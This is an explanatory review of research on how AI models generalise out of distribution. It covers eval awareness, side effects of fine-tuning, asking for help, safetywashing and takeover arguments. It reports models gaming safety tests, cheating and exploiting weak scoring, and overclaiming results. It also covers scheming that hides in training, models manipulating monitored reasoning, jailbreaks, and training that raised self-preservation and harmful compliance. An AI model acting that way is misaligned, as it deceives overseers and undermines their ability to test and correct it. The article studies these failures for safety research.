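All the training methods above try to prepare the model itself. A May 2026 paper argues that this can never be enough. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, define the inputs that a model can handle as

$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon(\Theta)=\{x:\exists\,\theta'\in\Theta\ \text{with}\ \mathbb{E}[L(f_{\theta'}(x),y)]\le\varepsilon\}.$$

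$\Theta$ contains every parameter setting that developers could realistically reach, $L$ is the loss and $\varepsilon$ is the largest acceptable loss. For some inputs, no setting in $\Theta$ gives an acceptable loss. Adjusting a model using only old data cannot give it information about yesterday's events, and the paper argues that some exact calculations are also beyond any realistic setting. A search engine can supply the recent information, and a calculator can do the calculations.

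The proposed agent first diagnoses how an input is unfamiliar, then chooses a response, such as searching, using a tool, adapting its parameters, declining to answer or asking a person. At least one of the available responses must use something outside the model. The agent then checks the result and tries again if the check fails. A system that searches before every answer doesn't qualify, because it neither diagnoses the input nor chooses a response.

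The paper reports no new experiments. Its central mathematical result is that a system can handle more inputs whenever outside resources supply something the model lacks, which Wang and colleagues themselves call tautological. They cite the success of search, tools and self-checking as indirect evidence, but few existing systems meet their full definition. They also concede that agents introduce new failures, such as retrieving the wrong document, and that this approach complements robust training rather than replacing it.

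The loop depends on the agent recognising when an input is unfamiliar. If it recognises 80% of unfamiliar inputs and responds correctly to 90% of those, it handles 72% of unfamiliar inputs correctly. Many of the other 28% would be confident mistakes of the kind the loop is meant to prevent. A check can catch some of these mistakes, but only if it does not fail on the same inputs as the model.

The argument is also about knowledge and accuracy, not values. The coffee-making robot could look up the price of the vase or ask its owner whether it matters, but it would do so only if it already treated breaking the vase as possibly wrong.

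## Predicting how a model will generalise, and acting cautiously when unsure

Developers who change one of a model's behaviours can unintentionally change others, as happened with emergent misalignment and persona steering. If they could predict these side effects, they could choose training that generalises as they intend. Where predictions fail, a model can still avoid harm if it detects that a situation is unfamiliar and then asks for help or holds back.

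### A matrix of side effects

*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, an October 2026 study by June Hunter and colleagues, covers 24 propensities, or tendencies to act in a certain way, including cooperation, flattery, power-seeking and concern for animals. The team strengthened one propensity at a time in a model, then had another model score its answers to test questions on all 24. The results form a matrix with a row for each propensity strengthened and a column for each one measured.

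The team strengthened traits in four ways. Two changed only the prompt, by adding either an instruction to show the trait (a system prompt) or eight example answers. The other two changed the model itself, by fine-tuning it on 50 examples or by rewarding the trait in reinforcement learning. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, the version of it from before its chatbot training, and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. The team did 240 runs in all, and did not use every method on every model.

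The side effect on trait $B$ of strengthening trait $A$ is

$$S(A\to B)=\frac{\bar z_B(\text{after})-\bar z_B(\text{before})}{\sigma_B},\qquad z=\log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

Here $q$ is an answer's score for $B$ as a fraction of the maximum, the bar marks an average over the test questions, and $\sigma_B$ measures how much $z$ varies between answers. The logarithm stretches the ends of the scale, so a rise from 95 to 98 out of 100 counts about twice as much as a rise from 50 to 60. Side effects were typically about a quarter as large as the change in the intended trait.

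The team then compared ways of forecasting the side effects of fine-tuning. In the table, a rank correlation of 1 means a forecast ranked all the side effects correctly, and 0 means it did no better than a random ranking.

| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt asking the same model for the trait | 0.58 |
| Average side effects of fine-tuning the model on other traits | 0.58 |
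| Reinforcement learning for the same trait | 0.42 |
| Predictions by Claude Opus 5.5 | up to 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on data that teach no particular trait | 0.34 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's predictions about itself | 0.24 |
| The reverse effect, of $B$ on $A$ | 0.18 |

With the best of these methods, a developer would try new training data on a small model first, but a correlation of 0.71 leaves about half the variation in the ranking unexplained. Using a system prompt takes much less compute and worked fairly well, while asking a language model to predict the outcome worked less well.

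Some of the side effects had little to do with the trait being trained. Predicting that each run would have the average side effects of the other runs was as accurate as predicting from the system prompt. In Qwen3.5-9B, this shared drift was strongly in the direction of the model's earlier version, as if almost any fine-tuning undid part of its training as a chatbot. A developer could foresee some of the damage without knowing what the model will learn from the new data.

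Other side effects were harder to foresee. Fine-tuning models for cooperation raised their compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 in the units above and their punitiveness by 0.62. It also made them less agreeable and less caring towards users, the opposite of what human psychology would suggest. Training a model to claim that it is sentient raised its tendency towards self-preservation by 1.10. Developers can't reliably find such links by training a model to be bad and seeing which harmless traits change, because the reverse effect was the worst predictor in the table.

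The examples could be part of the cause, because an answer that shows cooperation may also show willingness to do whatever the user wants. The team concedes that its examples never isolated a single trait. It also ran each combination only once, but the effects of cooperation and sentience training appeared in all three models, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

The matrix partly supports the idea that training shifts a model between kinds of character. Traits moved together in three clusters, which resemble groupings in human personality and account for about half of the variance. But fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for the same trait had different side effects, which should have been similar if character were all that mattered.

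### Which of several good policies a model learns

A policy is a rule for choosing what to do in each situation. When several policies do equally well in training, something other than the training score must determine which one a model learns. Daniel Tan, who led one of the two inoculation studies, proposes a research agenda on this problem in *Understanding and Controlling LLM Generalization*. He wants a large collection of tests that each train a model on something narrow and then measure a broader trait. Emergent misalignment is his standard example. Researchers could then see how remedies such as inoculation or filtering the pre-training data change what models tend to learn, and whether remedies that work separately also work together.

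Tan's main reason is that rewarding good behaviour may not remove scheming, because a scheming model already behaves well in training. A tendency to learn honest policies rather than deceptive ones would be a fallback. The agenda includes no results, and one reader questioned whether existing theory can help, since work on what networks tend to learn mostly deals with much simpler properties than scheming. Tan agrees and would rather study the high-level tendencies directly, by experiment. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes this approach, comparing how agents from more than 100 training pipelines behave in over 250 unfamiliar environments.

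In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a model whose competing policies are easy to see. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, on answers from two invented characters. Alice answers multiple-choice questions correctly if they carry the label "Distribution: A" and refuses if they carry the label "Distribution: B". Bob does the reverse. The questions under the two labels are identical. After training, the model answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half.

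The team then applied reinforcement learning to questions with label A only, rewarding correct answers whatever name the model used. The model soon answered as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on label A rose from 40% to 63%, while its accuracy on label B fell from 40% to zero. It could still answer the label B questions, since it answered the same ones under label A. When the team trained it on label B instead, the model came to answer mostly as Bob, and its accuracy on label A collapsed.

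A short calculation explains the result. Suppose the model is a mixture of fixed policies $\pi_i$ with adjustable weights:

$$\pi_w(y\mid x)=\sum_i w_i\,\pi_i(y\mid x),\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{\eta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta_j}}.$$

Let $r_i$ be the average reward of policy $i$ in training and $\bar r=\sum_i w_i r_i$ the average for the whole mixture. Training that follows the gradient of the reward changes each $\eta_i$ at the rate

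$$\dot\eta_i=w_i\,(r_i-\bar r).$$

Policies that do better than average gain weight, and in the long run only those with the highest reward $r^*$ survive. If policies 1 and 2 tie for the highest reward, then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{w_1}{w_2}=(w_1-w_2)(r^*-\bar r).$$

Whichever policy was more common at the start therefore increases its lead. The equations don't include how the policies behave outside training. A policy that is always safe and one that is safe only in training would earn the same reward, so their starting weights would determine which one becomes dominant. This suggests making the always-safe policy more likely before reinforcement learning begins. In real training, though, the policies themselves also change, and ordinary models don't divide so neatly into separate policies.

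In another experiment, Barzdukas and colleagues labelled tasks with the years 2024 to 2027. Training on 2025 tasks improved the model on those tasks, but it still did poorly on tasks from 2026 and 2027. Further training on 2026 tasks did not help with 2027 tasks. A developer who kept correcting such a model on its latest work would always find that it did poorly on the next year's tasks. The team built these failures deliberately, so they show that training can go wrong in this way, not that it often does.

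*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that an agent rewarded for satisfying an evaluator may learn to predict the evaluator's verdict instead of being honest. This can happen even if the evaluator was right about every training example, because honesty and predicting the verdict then earn the same reward.

### Tests that a model can recognise

Developers usually find out how a model generalises by testing it before release, which works only if the model acts in tests as it would in use. Many tests describe a situation in a paragraph and ask what the model would do. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* gives an invented example, in which a model at an AI company learns that a new version will replace it tomorrow and must say whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent actually in that position would see chat about lunch, a fire safety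 policy and a cheerful email about an upgrade. It would have to work out that the email concerned its own replacement, and it could act by running commands instead of choosing an option. Because the inputs and possible actions differ so much, a good answer is weak evidence about what the agent would do. The evidence so far is preliminary, but the gap that Gupta and colleagues found between refusals in chat and in tool use supports this conclusion.

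Even a realistic test can mislead if the model recognises it as a test. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a speaker from Apollo Research recalls that an earlier model said it might be in a test in perhaps 1% or 2% of cases. The speaker's team then saw much stronger signs of this awareness in OpenAI's o3, and some of the team's own alignment training at least doubled those signs. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to near the level of US models within months.

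In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (November 2026), Hsu and Arnesen of OpenAI compared models' decisions in tests with similar decisions in real use. They studied long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide how to respond. All six models did worse in the tests, although one might expect a model to behave better when it spots a safety test.

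The likely explanation is that the models misjudged what the tests were for. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true aim or a false one changed its results substantially, in opposite directions. The gap between behaviour in tests and in use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong aim. A model that believed a test measured persistence, for example, might carry on despite a warning that it was supposed to obey. Test results can therefore exaggerate the danger in use as well as hide it.

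An informal experiment on a newer model shows the more familiar danger, that a model behaves better when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and it cheated 34% of the time. The rate fell to 7% when peralice added the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." With the same line, the previous version, Fable 5.1, only went from 57% to 53%. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's result, perhaps because the added line reveals what the test measures as well as that it is a test.

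Fable 5.2 also cheated far less than other models on most of peralice's other traps. But it did exploit flaws in the scoring of an ordinary programming task, and overall it seemed about as prone as Claude Opus 5.5 to overclaim and take advantage of weak checks. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the results hold up, a low rate of cheating on obvious traps would be poor evidence of honesty elsewhere.

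Developers can make tests harder for a model to recognise by building them from real use. OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the old model's reply and has the new model answer. This also avoids a bias in ordinary tests, which developers design around faults they already have in mind. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* evaluates the method on four releases in the GPT-5 series, including GPT-5.4, for which the researchers made their predictions before seeing the outcome. Where the rate of some misbehaviour changed at least 1.5-fold, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. Signs that the model suspected a test were also much closer to those in real use.

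The method is harder to apply to agents, because someone has to simulate realistic responses from every tool the agent calls. It also measures behaviour only on past conversations, which won't cover any new kinds of work that people start giving the new model.

### Asking for help in CoinRun

Plaut accepts that training and testing will always miss some unfamiliar situations, and proposes that agents deal with these as they arise. A person can't watch everything every agent does, or react fast enough to stop a bad action, and AI monitors can misgeneralise too. He therefore wants agents to recognise when they are uncertain or in an unfamiliar situation, ask for help, and do something safe until it arrives. One person might be able to supervise many agents this way, because the supervisor wouldn't have to find the problems, as in most schemes for supervising AI.

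Czempin, Plaut and colleagues (2026) tested this on an agent that had learned to run past the coin. At each step, the agent could continue or hand over to a mentor, which then played the rest of the level. The team compared each method of deciding when to ask for help with a baseline that handed over at the start of randomly chosen levels. A useful method should score more points than the baseline when both ask equally often.

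Two standard methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs failed. An ensemble triggers a request for help when several separately trained networks disagree. Support vector data description (SVDD) draws a boundary around the training examples and triggers a request for help when an input falls outside it. Plaut suspects both failed because a small yellow object in a new place is a much subtler change than these methods usually have to detect.

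Two simple rules did best. One asks for help when the agent's most probable action has a probability below some threshold. The other, which did best of all, ignores the situation and asks at every step with a fixed probability $q$. By step $t$, it has asked with probability

$$1-(1-q)^t.$$

With $q=1\%$, the chance that the agent has asked for help at least once is 26% after 30 steps and 95% after 300. An agent that collects the coin quickly will usually finish before it asks, while one that has run past the coin and is still wandering will probably get help.

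That rule works only because running to the wrong place is harmless in CoinRun. If the far wall killed the agent, it would often die before it asked for help. Plaut worries more about wrong goals that are harmful and would like to see the experiment repeated with one. He describes all the methods as moderately successful at best.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), an earlier version of the experiment, gives another reason why detection is hard. Asking for help consistently improved the agent's performance, but methods that relied on its internal state asked only after it had already gone wrong. Further analysis suggested that the internal state did not represent the coin at all. The agent could collect the coin in training while ignoring it. A detector that uses only the internal state cannot detect a change in something that state does not represent.

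### Signs of uncertainty in language models

Language models have learned about far more of the world, so their internal states may be more informative. Plaut and two colleagues tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions from five datasets and examined the probability each model gave to its chosen answer. In chat models, these probabilities did not match how often the answers were right, but they still helped to separate right answers from wrong ones, especially in more capable models. For example, a model that gave 90% to every right answer and 80% to every wrong one would be badly calibrated, but a threshold of 85% would identify all its mistakes. However, a single question with fixed options is much easier to assess than a long task.

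Detectors of unfamiliar inputs can also help monitors that read conversations. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes a study that added two measures of unfamiliarity to such a monitor. The share of bad conversations it caught rose from 39% to 45%, a bigger improvement than the team got from a monitor with 20 times as many parameters.

### Permission to quit

For agents that use tools, the simplest form of caution is to stop. Vamshi Krishna Bonagiri, Plaut and colleagues (2025) tested 12 language models on 144 simulated tasks and had another model rate each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness. They ran every task once with normal instructions, once with a sentence saying the agent could quit at any time, and once with detailed instructions on when it must quit. The detailed instructions covered cases where the agent needed more information or could not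 rule out bad consequences.

| Added instruction | Change in safety | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent may quit | +0.17 | −0.01 |
| The agent must quit in certain situations | +0.40 | −0.03 |

For the commercial models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, safety rose by 0.64 on average, though some lost more helpfulness. The method only requires adding a few lines to a prompt, so anyone can use it. The small loss of helpfulness suggests that the models used some judgement. An agent that took the detailed instructions literally would quit almost every task, since it can rarely rule out every bad consequence.

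The experiment does not show that quitting caused the improvement, because the detailed instructions also remind the agent to be careful, and the team had not yet tested a reminder without the option to quit. All the tasks came from one benchmark with simulated tools.

Stopping is not always safe. A robot that stops halfway through an operation, or a car that stops on a motorway, may do more harm than one that carries on. Plaut therefore uses the broader idea of a fallback policy that people know to be safe, which may or may not mean doing nothing. Someone has to design such a policy for each kind of work.

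### Guarantees for learning with a mentor

Most learning algorithms with mathematical guarantees rely on trial and error, so they assume the learner can recover from any mistake. Plaut illustrates the problem with an example in which an agent chooses between two actions. One leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and the other to a reward of 0 forever. The agent can't tell them apart beforehand, and if it tries the wrong one, it can never go back.

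A mentor can solve this by demonstrating the right action. Plaut and colleagues studied an agent that mostly follows a standard learning algorithm but asks the mentor when its situation is too unlike any it has met before. Let $Q(T)$ be the number of requests in the first $T$ steps, and let the regret be the reward the agent loses compared with the mentor:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\mathbb{E}[r_t^{\text{mentor}}]-\mathbb{E}[r_t^{\text{agent}}]\big).$$

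They proved that, under their assumptions, both $\mathrm{Reg}(T)/T$ and $Q(T)/T$ go to zero as $T$ grows. The agent eventually performs almost as well as the mentor while asking less and less often. If the total number of requests grew like $\sqrt{T}$, there would be 100 in the first 10,000 steps and 1,000 in the first million, so the rate would fall from 1% to 0.1%. An irreparable mistake would reduce the agent's reward at every later step, so the result also limits how likely such mistakes can be.

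The main assumption is that lessons carry over between similar situations, but less reliably as the situations become less alike. For example, doctors would probably treat a 3 mm spot on an X-ray much like a 3.1 mm one. The algorithm also has to measure similarity perfectly. No real detector can do this, and the CoinRun detectors did it badly. Plaut offers the theorem as support for the general idea and does not intend the algorithm for practical use.

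Liaw and Plaut (2026) proved a similar result for an agent with no mentor, which can either act or fall back on a safe option worth 0. They assume that the value of acting is positive in familiar situations and does not fall suddenly as situations become less familiar. If acting is worth 1 in a familiar situation and loses at most 2 for each unit of distance from it, then acting is no worse than the safe option within half a unit. The agent can explore outwards from there, learning where to act while keeping its mistakes small. The assumption fails where a small difference has drastic consequences, such as the last step before a cliff edge.

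### Requests, costs and unwilling agents

An agent that asks for help too often will overwhelm the people who have to answer. Suppose 1% of situations are unfamiliar, and a detector flags 80% of these but also 5% of the familiar ones. The agent would then ask for help in 0.8% + 4.95% = 5.75% of situations, and about 86% of its requests would be needless. People who get mostly needless requests may start to approve them without looking. Plaut replies that, at least where the stakes are high, nobody should deploy agents that people can't partly supervise.

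Companies may still deploy agents that act without asking for help, because an agent that keeps stopping to ask is slower and costs more to run. Plaut expects this pressure, which is why he also studies caution without outside help. The small loss of helpfulness in the quitting experiment suggests that an agent can be cautious in this way and remain almost as helpful. But the loss will be greater in work full of unfamiliar situations, where an agent most needs caution.

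An agent that doesn't want to ask is a harder problem. Plaut agrees that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty. He offers his approach as part of the training that should prevent such agents, not as a way to catch them after release. He would make the agent uncertain about its own objective so that it has a reason to find out what people want.

Suppose the coffee-making robot would have to break the vase to make the coffee. Going ahead is worth 1 if the vase doesn't matter to the owner and $-10$ if it does, stopping is worth 0, and asking first subtracts 0.1. If the robot assigns a 30% chance to the vase mattering, going ahead is worth $0.7\times1-0.3\times10=-2.3$ on average. Asking, and going ahead only with permission, is worth $0.7\times1-0.1=0.6$ on average, so asking is best. But if the robot is certain that the vase doesn't matter, going ahead is worth 1 and asking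 only 0.9.

A robot therefore has no incentive to ask for help when it is confident but wrong, as the CoinRun agent was about where to go. The incentive would not restrain a deceptive agent either, because such an agent already knows what people want. The habit of asking also has to generalise. An agent that learned it in training might ask only in situations that resemble training, and one that can recognise tests might ask for help in every test but stop once it is deployed.

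## Objections to putting robust generalisation ahead of capability work

Researchers and computing power that go into robust generalisation cannot also go into making models more capable. Putting robust generalisation first means giving it the next researcher or pound, but capability work can continue alongside it.

The case for putting robust generalisation first starts from the premise that capability will advance anyway. Companies compete to sell more capable models and increasingly use those models to develop the next ones. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI said its experiments per researcher had reached a record in mid-August. People still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours.

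Reliability has no comparable momentum. FAR.AI's *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) concludes that reliability is the neglected problem. It describes a July meeting of nearly 200 people from companies, universities and governments, where Stephan Rabanser, who led the study of agent reliability, said that models now cope well with faulty tools but can still fail when a request is reworded. FAR.AI itself works on reliability, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

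Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, which sells AI models, takes a similar view in *An Alien Mind* (2026). He calls generalisation the fundamental challenge of alignment because smarter models encounter situations less and less like those they were trained on. He warns that progress on alignment that generalises may not sufficiently outpace progress in general intelligence.

### Robust abilities and robust values

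Some objections apply only to robust abilities or only to robust values. In unfamiliar conditions, a system with robust abilities can still do its job, and one with robust values still acts as people intend. In an unfamiliar kitchen, the coffee-making robot needs robust abilities to find the mugs and robust values to leave the vase alone.

Pachocki similarly distinguishes goal alignment (trying to achieve the goal one is given) from value alignment (keeping to general principles when instructions conflict or the situation is unfamiliar or hostile). He considers value alignment more important in the long term and describes weaknesses in both of the main ways to train it.

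Developers can reward behaviour that fits a written specification, which works well on average but depends on which situations the training covered. In an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI's agents respected a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that violated the spirit of their training. Developers can also build on the good conduct that a model has learned from human writing, but training it hard enough on very difficult goals can then teach it to bend its well-meaning reasoning to justify whatever achieves them.

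### Safety gains that come from capability

An agent that copes with unfamiliar software can do more jobs, including harmful ones. Research on generalisation may therefore make systems more powerful, whatever their aims. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, tries to avoid such work, and commits on its page *CAIS AI Safety Research* not to pursue research that improves safety by improving a model's general capabilities.

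The rule does not exclude all work on robustness, and the Center has published a good deal of it. But applying the rule requires some way to tell the two kinds of work apart. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, a study led from the Center, proposed measuring how closely safety tests track capability. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge, and put them on a common scale. Model $i$'s capability score is

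$$c_i=\sum_j B_{ij}v_j,$$

where $B_{ij}$ is its score on test $j$ and the weights $v_j$ are those that best separate the models. This one number captured about 71% of the variation in the scores. The team then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100% means that the rankings match, and a negative one means that more capable models tended to do worse. For comparison, the mathematics scores of two American college entrance exams have a correlation of 81.5%.

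| Test | What a high score requires | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Recognising natural photographs that are hard for classifiers | 97.9% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Three sets of jailbreaks | Refusing despite the jailbreak | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Attacked ImageNet images | Recognising images altered to cause errors | −41.8% |
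| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding power-seeking and harm in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

The study used accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs as the measure of capability for the two image tests. Scores on about half of all its safety tests closely tracked capability. A company could raise those scores by training a larger model and then present the result as progress on safety, which the paper calls safetywashing.

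The results support the objection for some kinds of robustness but not for others. The ability to handle unusual photographs is almost the same as general classification ability, but a chatbot can improve without getting better at resisting jailbreaks. Ren and colleagues cautiously suggest that scores on tests of ethical knowledge correlate with capability, while scores on tests of propensities may not. The Center for AI Safety later found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest. The objection is therefore stronger against work on abilities than against work on values.

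However, a correlation between test scores does not show what a particular research project will do. A new training method could improve both honesty and general ability. Pachocki says that concrete progress on alignment has usually been intertwined with general progress. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback was essential to building the first AI assistants. A strict reading of the Center's rule might have excluded that research and whatever it contributed to safety.

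### Keeping the research secret

One response to the danger is to do the research but not publish it. Sutskever told Patel that he had many opinions about how to make models generalise as people do, but that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely". He did not say whether his reasons were commercial or about safety. *Can We Robustly Align AI Without (Dual-Use) Knowledge of Generalization?*, a draft post by a robustness researcher, gives the safety reason that robust alignment seems to require knowledge of generalisation, but developing that knowledge in public would be destabilising. The researcher does not know how to resolve this.

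Secrecy can slow the spread of a method, but it also prevents other researchers from checking the method or using it for safety. Secrecy doesn't stop the company that owns the method from building more powerful systems, and it may not last long. Sutskever expects that when one company releases a much better learner, its rivals will at least know that something different is possible and will try to work out how it was done.

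### A wrong aim that generalises well

A system with a wrong aim can currently achieve less because it is fragile, so improving its abilities could make it more dangerous. Sutskever said of advanced AI that "the whole problem is the power". He thinks people might dislike the results even if a sufficiently powerful system single-mindedly pursued something sensible, such as care for sentient life. He would like to cap the power of the most powerful systems but is not sure how.

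The objection applies more to abilities than to values, since the danger is that abilities become robust first. Some methods, such as training on the reasons for good conduct, target values directly, but nobody knows how far researchers can make values more robust without doing the same for abilities. If a single principle of learning explains why people are so robust, as Sutskever believes, a model that used it might become more robust in both at once. The outcome could then depend on the goals the model already had.

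### Whether companies will pay for it anyway

Companies have a reason to fund this research, because customers want agents that don't break things. At the Seoul workshop, Adam Gleave called unreliability one of the main obstacles to using AI in the real world. Sutskever's company, which is investigating his ideas about generalisation, had raised $3 billion by November 2025.

Gleave does not expect this to be enough. Serious failures are rare, so even a year of testing provides little evidence of how often they will happen. Developers have benchmarks for how well a model writes code but none for how often it will delete a company's main database. He also knows of no recipe for reliability on which a company could spend billions with predictable results. Sutskever made a similar point about research in general, saying that companies love scaling because it is a lower-risk investment than telling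 researchers to come up with something.

Companies also have too little reason to prevent harm to other people. Suppose a failure has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing £1 billion of damage, of which the company would have to pay £100 million. Preventing it is worth £1 million a year to society but only £100,000 a year to the company, so the company would not spend £500,000 a year on prevention. Stricter liability would reduce the difference.

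Commercial pressure should do most to improve models' abilities and ordinary instruction-following, because customers soon notice when these fail, and least to improve behaviour in rare or hostile situations. The need for outside funding depends on how much companies already spend on improving behaviour in those situations, which they have little reason to disclose.

### Whether scale and wider data will solve it

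Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to avoid problems that scale is likely to fix. If scores on a test closely track capability, the next generation of models will probably do better on it without special effort. By this reasoning, designing new methods for recognising unusual photographs has little point.

The negative correlations in the table suggest that scale will not fix everything, but some of them are weak evidence, though the result for sycophancy is harder to dismiss. With only 26 models, a correlation of about −30% could easily be due to chance. The figure for attacked images comes from classifiers trained adversarially, which tends to reduce ordinary accuracy in exchange for robustness.

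More recent reports are mixed. Kellin Pelrine of FAR.AI said in Seoul that leading proprietary models had become much harder to jailbreak over the previous year, and that GPT-5.5 resisted well even without external filters. The improvement could be due to deliberate safety training as much as to scale. Changyi Li of Fudan University found that models that seem safe in normal conditions can fail under pressure, and that stronger models sometimes fail worse. Stronger models refuse obvious harm more reliably, but they are better at finding a loophole when the harm is part of a realistic task.

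Sutskever doubts that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. Wider data could make unfamiliar situations rarer but, as Plaut argues, would never eliminate them. The steady improvement of recent models gives optimists about scale a good case on abilities, but it is unclear which failures in values will disappear with scale and which will grow.

### A decade of limited progress

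Amodei and colleagues listed distribution shift among the main safety problems in 2016, but specialised methods for handling it in image classifiers have since struggled to beat well-tuned ordinary training. Pachocki says there is still no satisfactory theory of generalisation, and that we seem unlikely to get one soon without help from more powerful AI. He therefore considers the ability to test alignment methods arguably even more important than the methods themselves. A sceptic could go further and spend the money for generalisation research on limiting the damage when systems fail.

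In the earlier formula for yearly harm, halving the chance of failure reduces harm as much as halving the damage per failure, so the choice depends on which is easier. Some ways to limit damage are easy and don't rely on generalisation. For example, an agent without access to a database cannot delete it, however badly it misjudges the situation. But such limits make the agent less useful, and companies will want to relax them.

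Other ways to limit damage rely on learned systems that can fail too. OpenAI checks its models mainly by monitoring the reasoning they write out before acting. It avoids rewarding or punishing that reasoning directly, so that training gives models no incentive to hide bad intentions in it. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on this monitoring less and less, partly because models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning and partly because they can do more without writing it out. FAR.AI's testers rarely get past every safeguard on the leading proprietary models, but they often find that all but one have failed, in which case a single new attack could defeat the whole system.

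Robustness research has also gone better than the objection implies. Pelrine thinks that making proprietary models resist jailbreaks now depends more on good engineering and wide adoption than on scientific breakthroughs. This is progress on one kind of behaviour under attack, but it does not show that researchers can make values robust in general. Nobody yet knows whether another decade of work would achieve that, which is a reason to fund both approaches.

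### Avoiding a few grave acts

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that current training produces systems with inhuman drives that happen to lead to good behaviour in training. They argue that a superintelligent system would take control and pursue those drives, leaving a world with almost nothing that people value. If they are right, safety might seem to require a system whose values match people's almost exactly.

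The philosopher Joe Carlsmith disagrees in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, an essay he published in November 2025, shortly before joining Anthropic. He thinks developers should not try to build a system they could trust to run the world. They need one that follows instructions and rejects certain grave acts, such as seizing power or resisting being shut down. Write $f(x)$ for what the system does in situation $x$ and $h(x)$ for what a trustworthy person would do. Fully human-like generalisation would require

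$$f(x)=h(x)\quad\text{for every } x.$$

Carlsmith's standard is closer to

$$f(x)\notin G(x)\quad\text{for every } x\in D,$$

where $G(x)$ contains the grave acts available in situation $x$, and $D$ contains only the dangerous situations that the system actually meets.

Carlsmith draws a comparison with image classifiers, which make mistakes that no person would but still recognise most unfamiliar cats. Similarly, a system might be guided by "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty in training but differs from it in some other cases. The difference is dangerous only if it appears in a situation that actually arises and leads to serious harm. Carlsmith also thinks that a concept can be less exact if a system uses it to rule out actions instead of maximising it, just as picking out cats in new photographs is more forgiving than creating the most cat-like image possible.

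Carlsmith's argument lowers the standard for generalisation but still requires it. Developers can't safely train a system by giving it real opportunities to seize power, so its refusals have to carry over from safe situations to dangerous ones. Carlsmith says this requires a science of generalisation. He accepts that inhuman motives make the outcome harder to predict, and that reliability must be far higher than for image classifiers. He also considers relying on superintelligent systems with such motives extremely dangerous.

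Even very reliable refusals will sometimes fail given enough opportunities. Carlsmith hopes people could handle occasional failures with help from the many systems that still follow instructions. This might work for moderately capable systems, but not if a single act did irreversible harm.

A system with a long-term goal may look for routes that its prohibitions don't cover. One that refuses to lie might mislead people with true statements. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect a superintelligent system to constantly face situations unlike those in its training. Carlsmith suggests two ways to narrow the gap between training and use. Developers could increase a system's capability only while it has no dangerous options, then train and test it thoroughly at the new level. They could also keep checking a random sample of its real tasks, so that it couldn't tell dangerous opportunities from tasks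 that people will check.

Carlsmith's objection depends on how fragile such refusals would be, and he points out that nobody has made a rigorous case about that. The objection also concerns only values, and a system that would never seize power could still misread an X-ray from an unfamiliar hospital.

### The costs of delay

If work on generalisation slows the development of more capable AI, people will wait longer for its benefits. Pachocki mentions new therapies, scientific advances and material abundance. But he thinks the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is defence against other AI. Models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and he sees a narrow window in which to use the best available models to secure the most critical systems. Less careful rivals might also overtake a developer that slowed down alone.

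Prioritising generalisation doesn't always cause delay. If unreliability holds back the use of AI, as Gleave says, fixing it could bring some of the benefits sooner. Defensive systems also need to be robust, because attackers will try methods those systems have never encountered.

Patel argued that using a technology is a way to make it safer. Aeroplanes and Linux improved mainly because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them. Sutskever said he now places more importance on releasing AI gradually and in advance. This argument favours early use over long preparation, but it works only for failures that people notice and can recover from.

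Where priority does mean slowing down, the decision depends on how rivals respond. Let $L$ be the loss from a catastrophe and $B$ the benefits that people give up by waiting. Let $a$ be the reduction in the chance of catastrophe from the careful developers' own systems, and $b$ the increase because rivals gain ground. Slowing down is worthwhile if

$$(a-b)\,L>B.$$

If $a$ is 2 percentage points and $b$ is 3, slowing down does harm even when $B$ is zero. An agreement that also slowed the rivals would reduce $b$ and could make slowing down beneficial.

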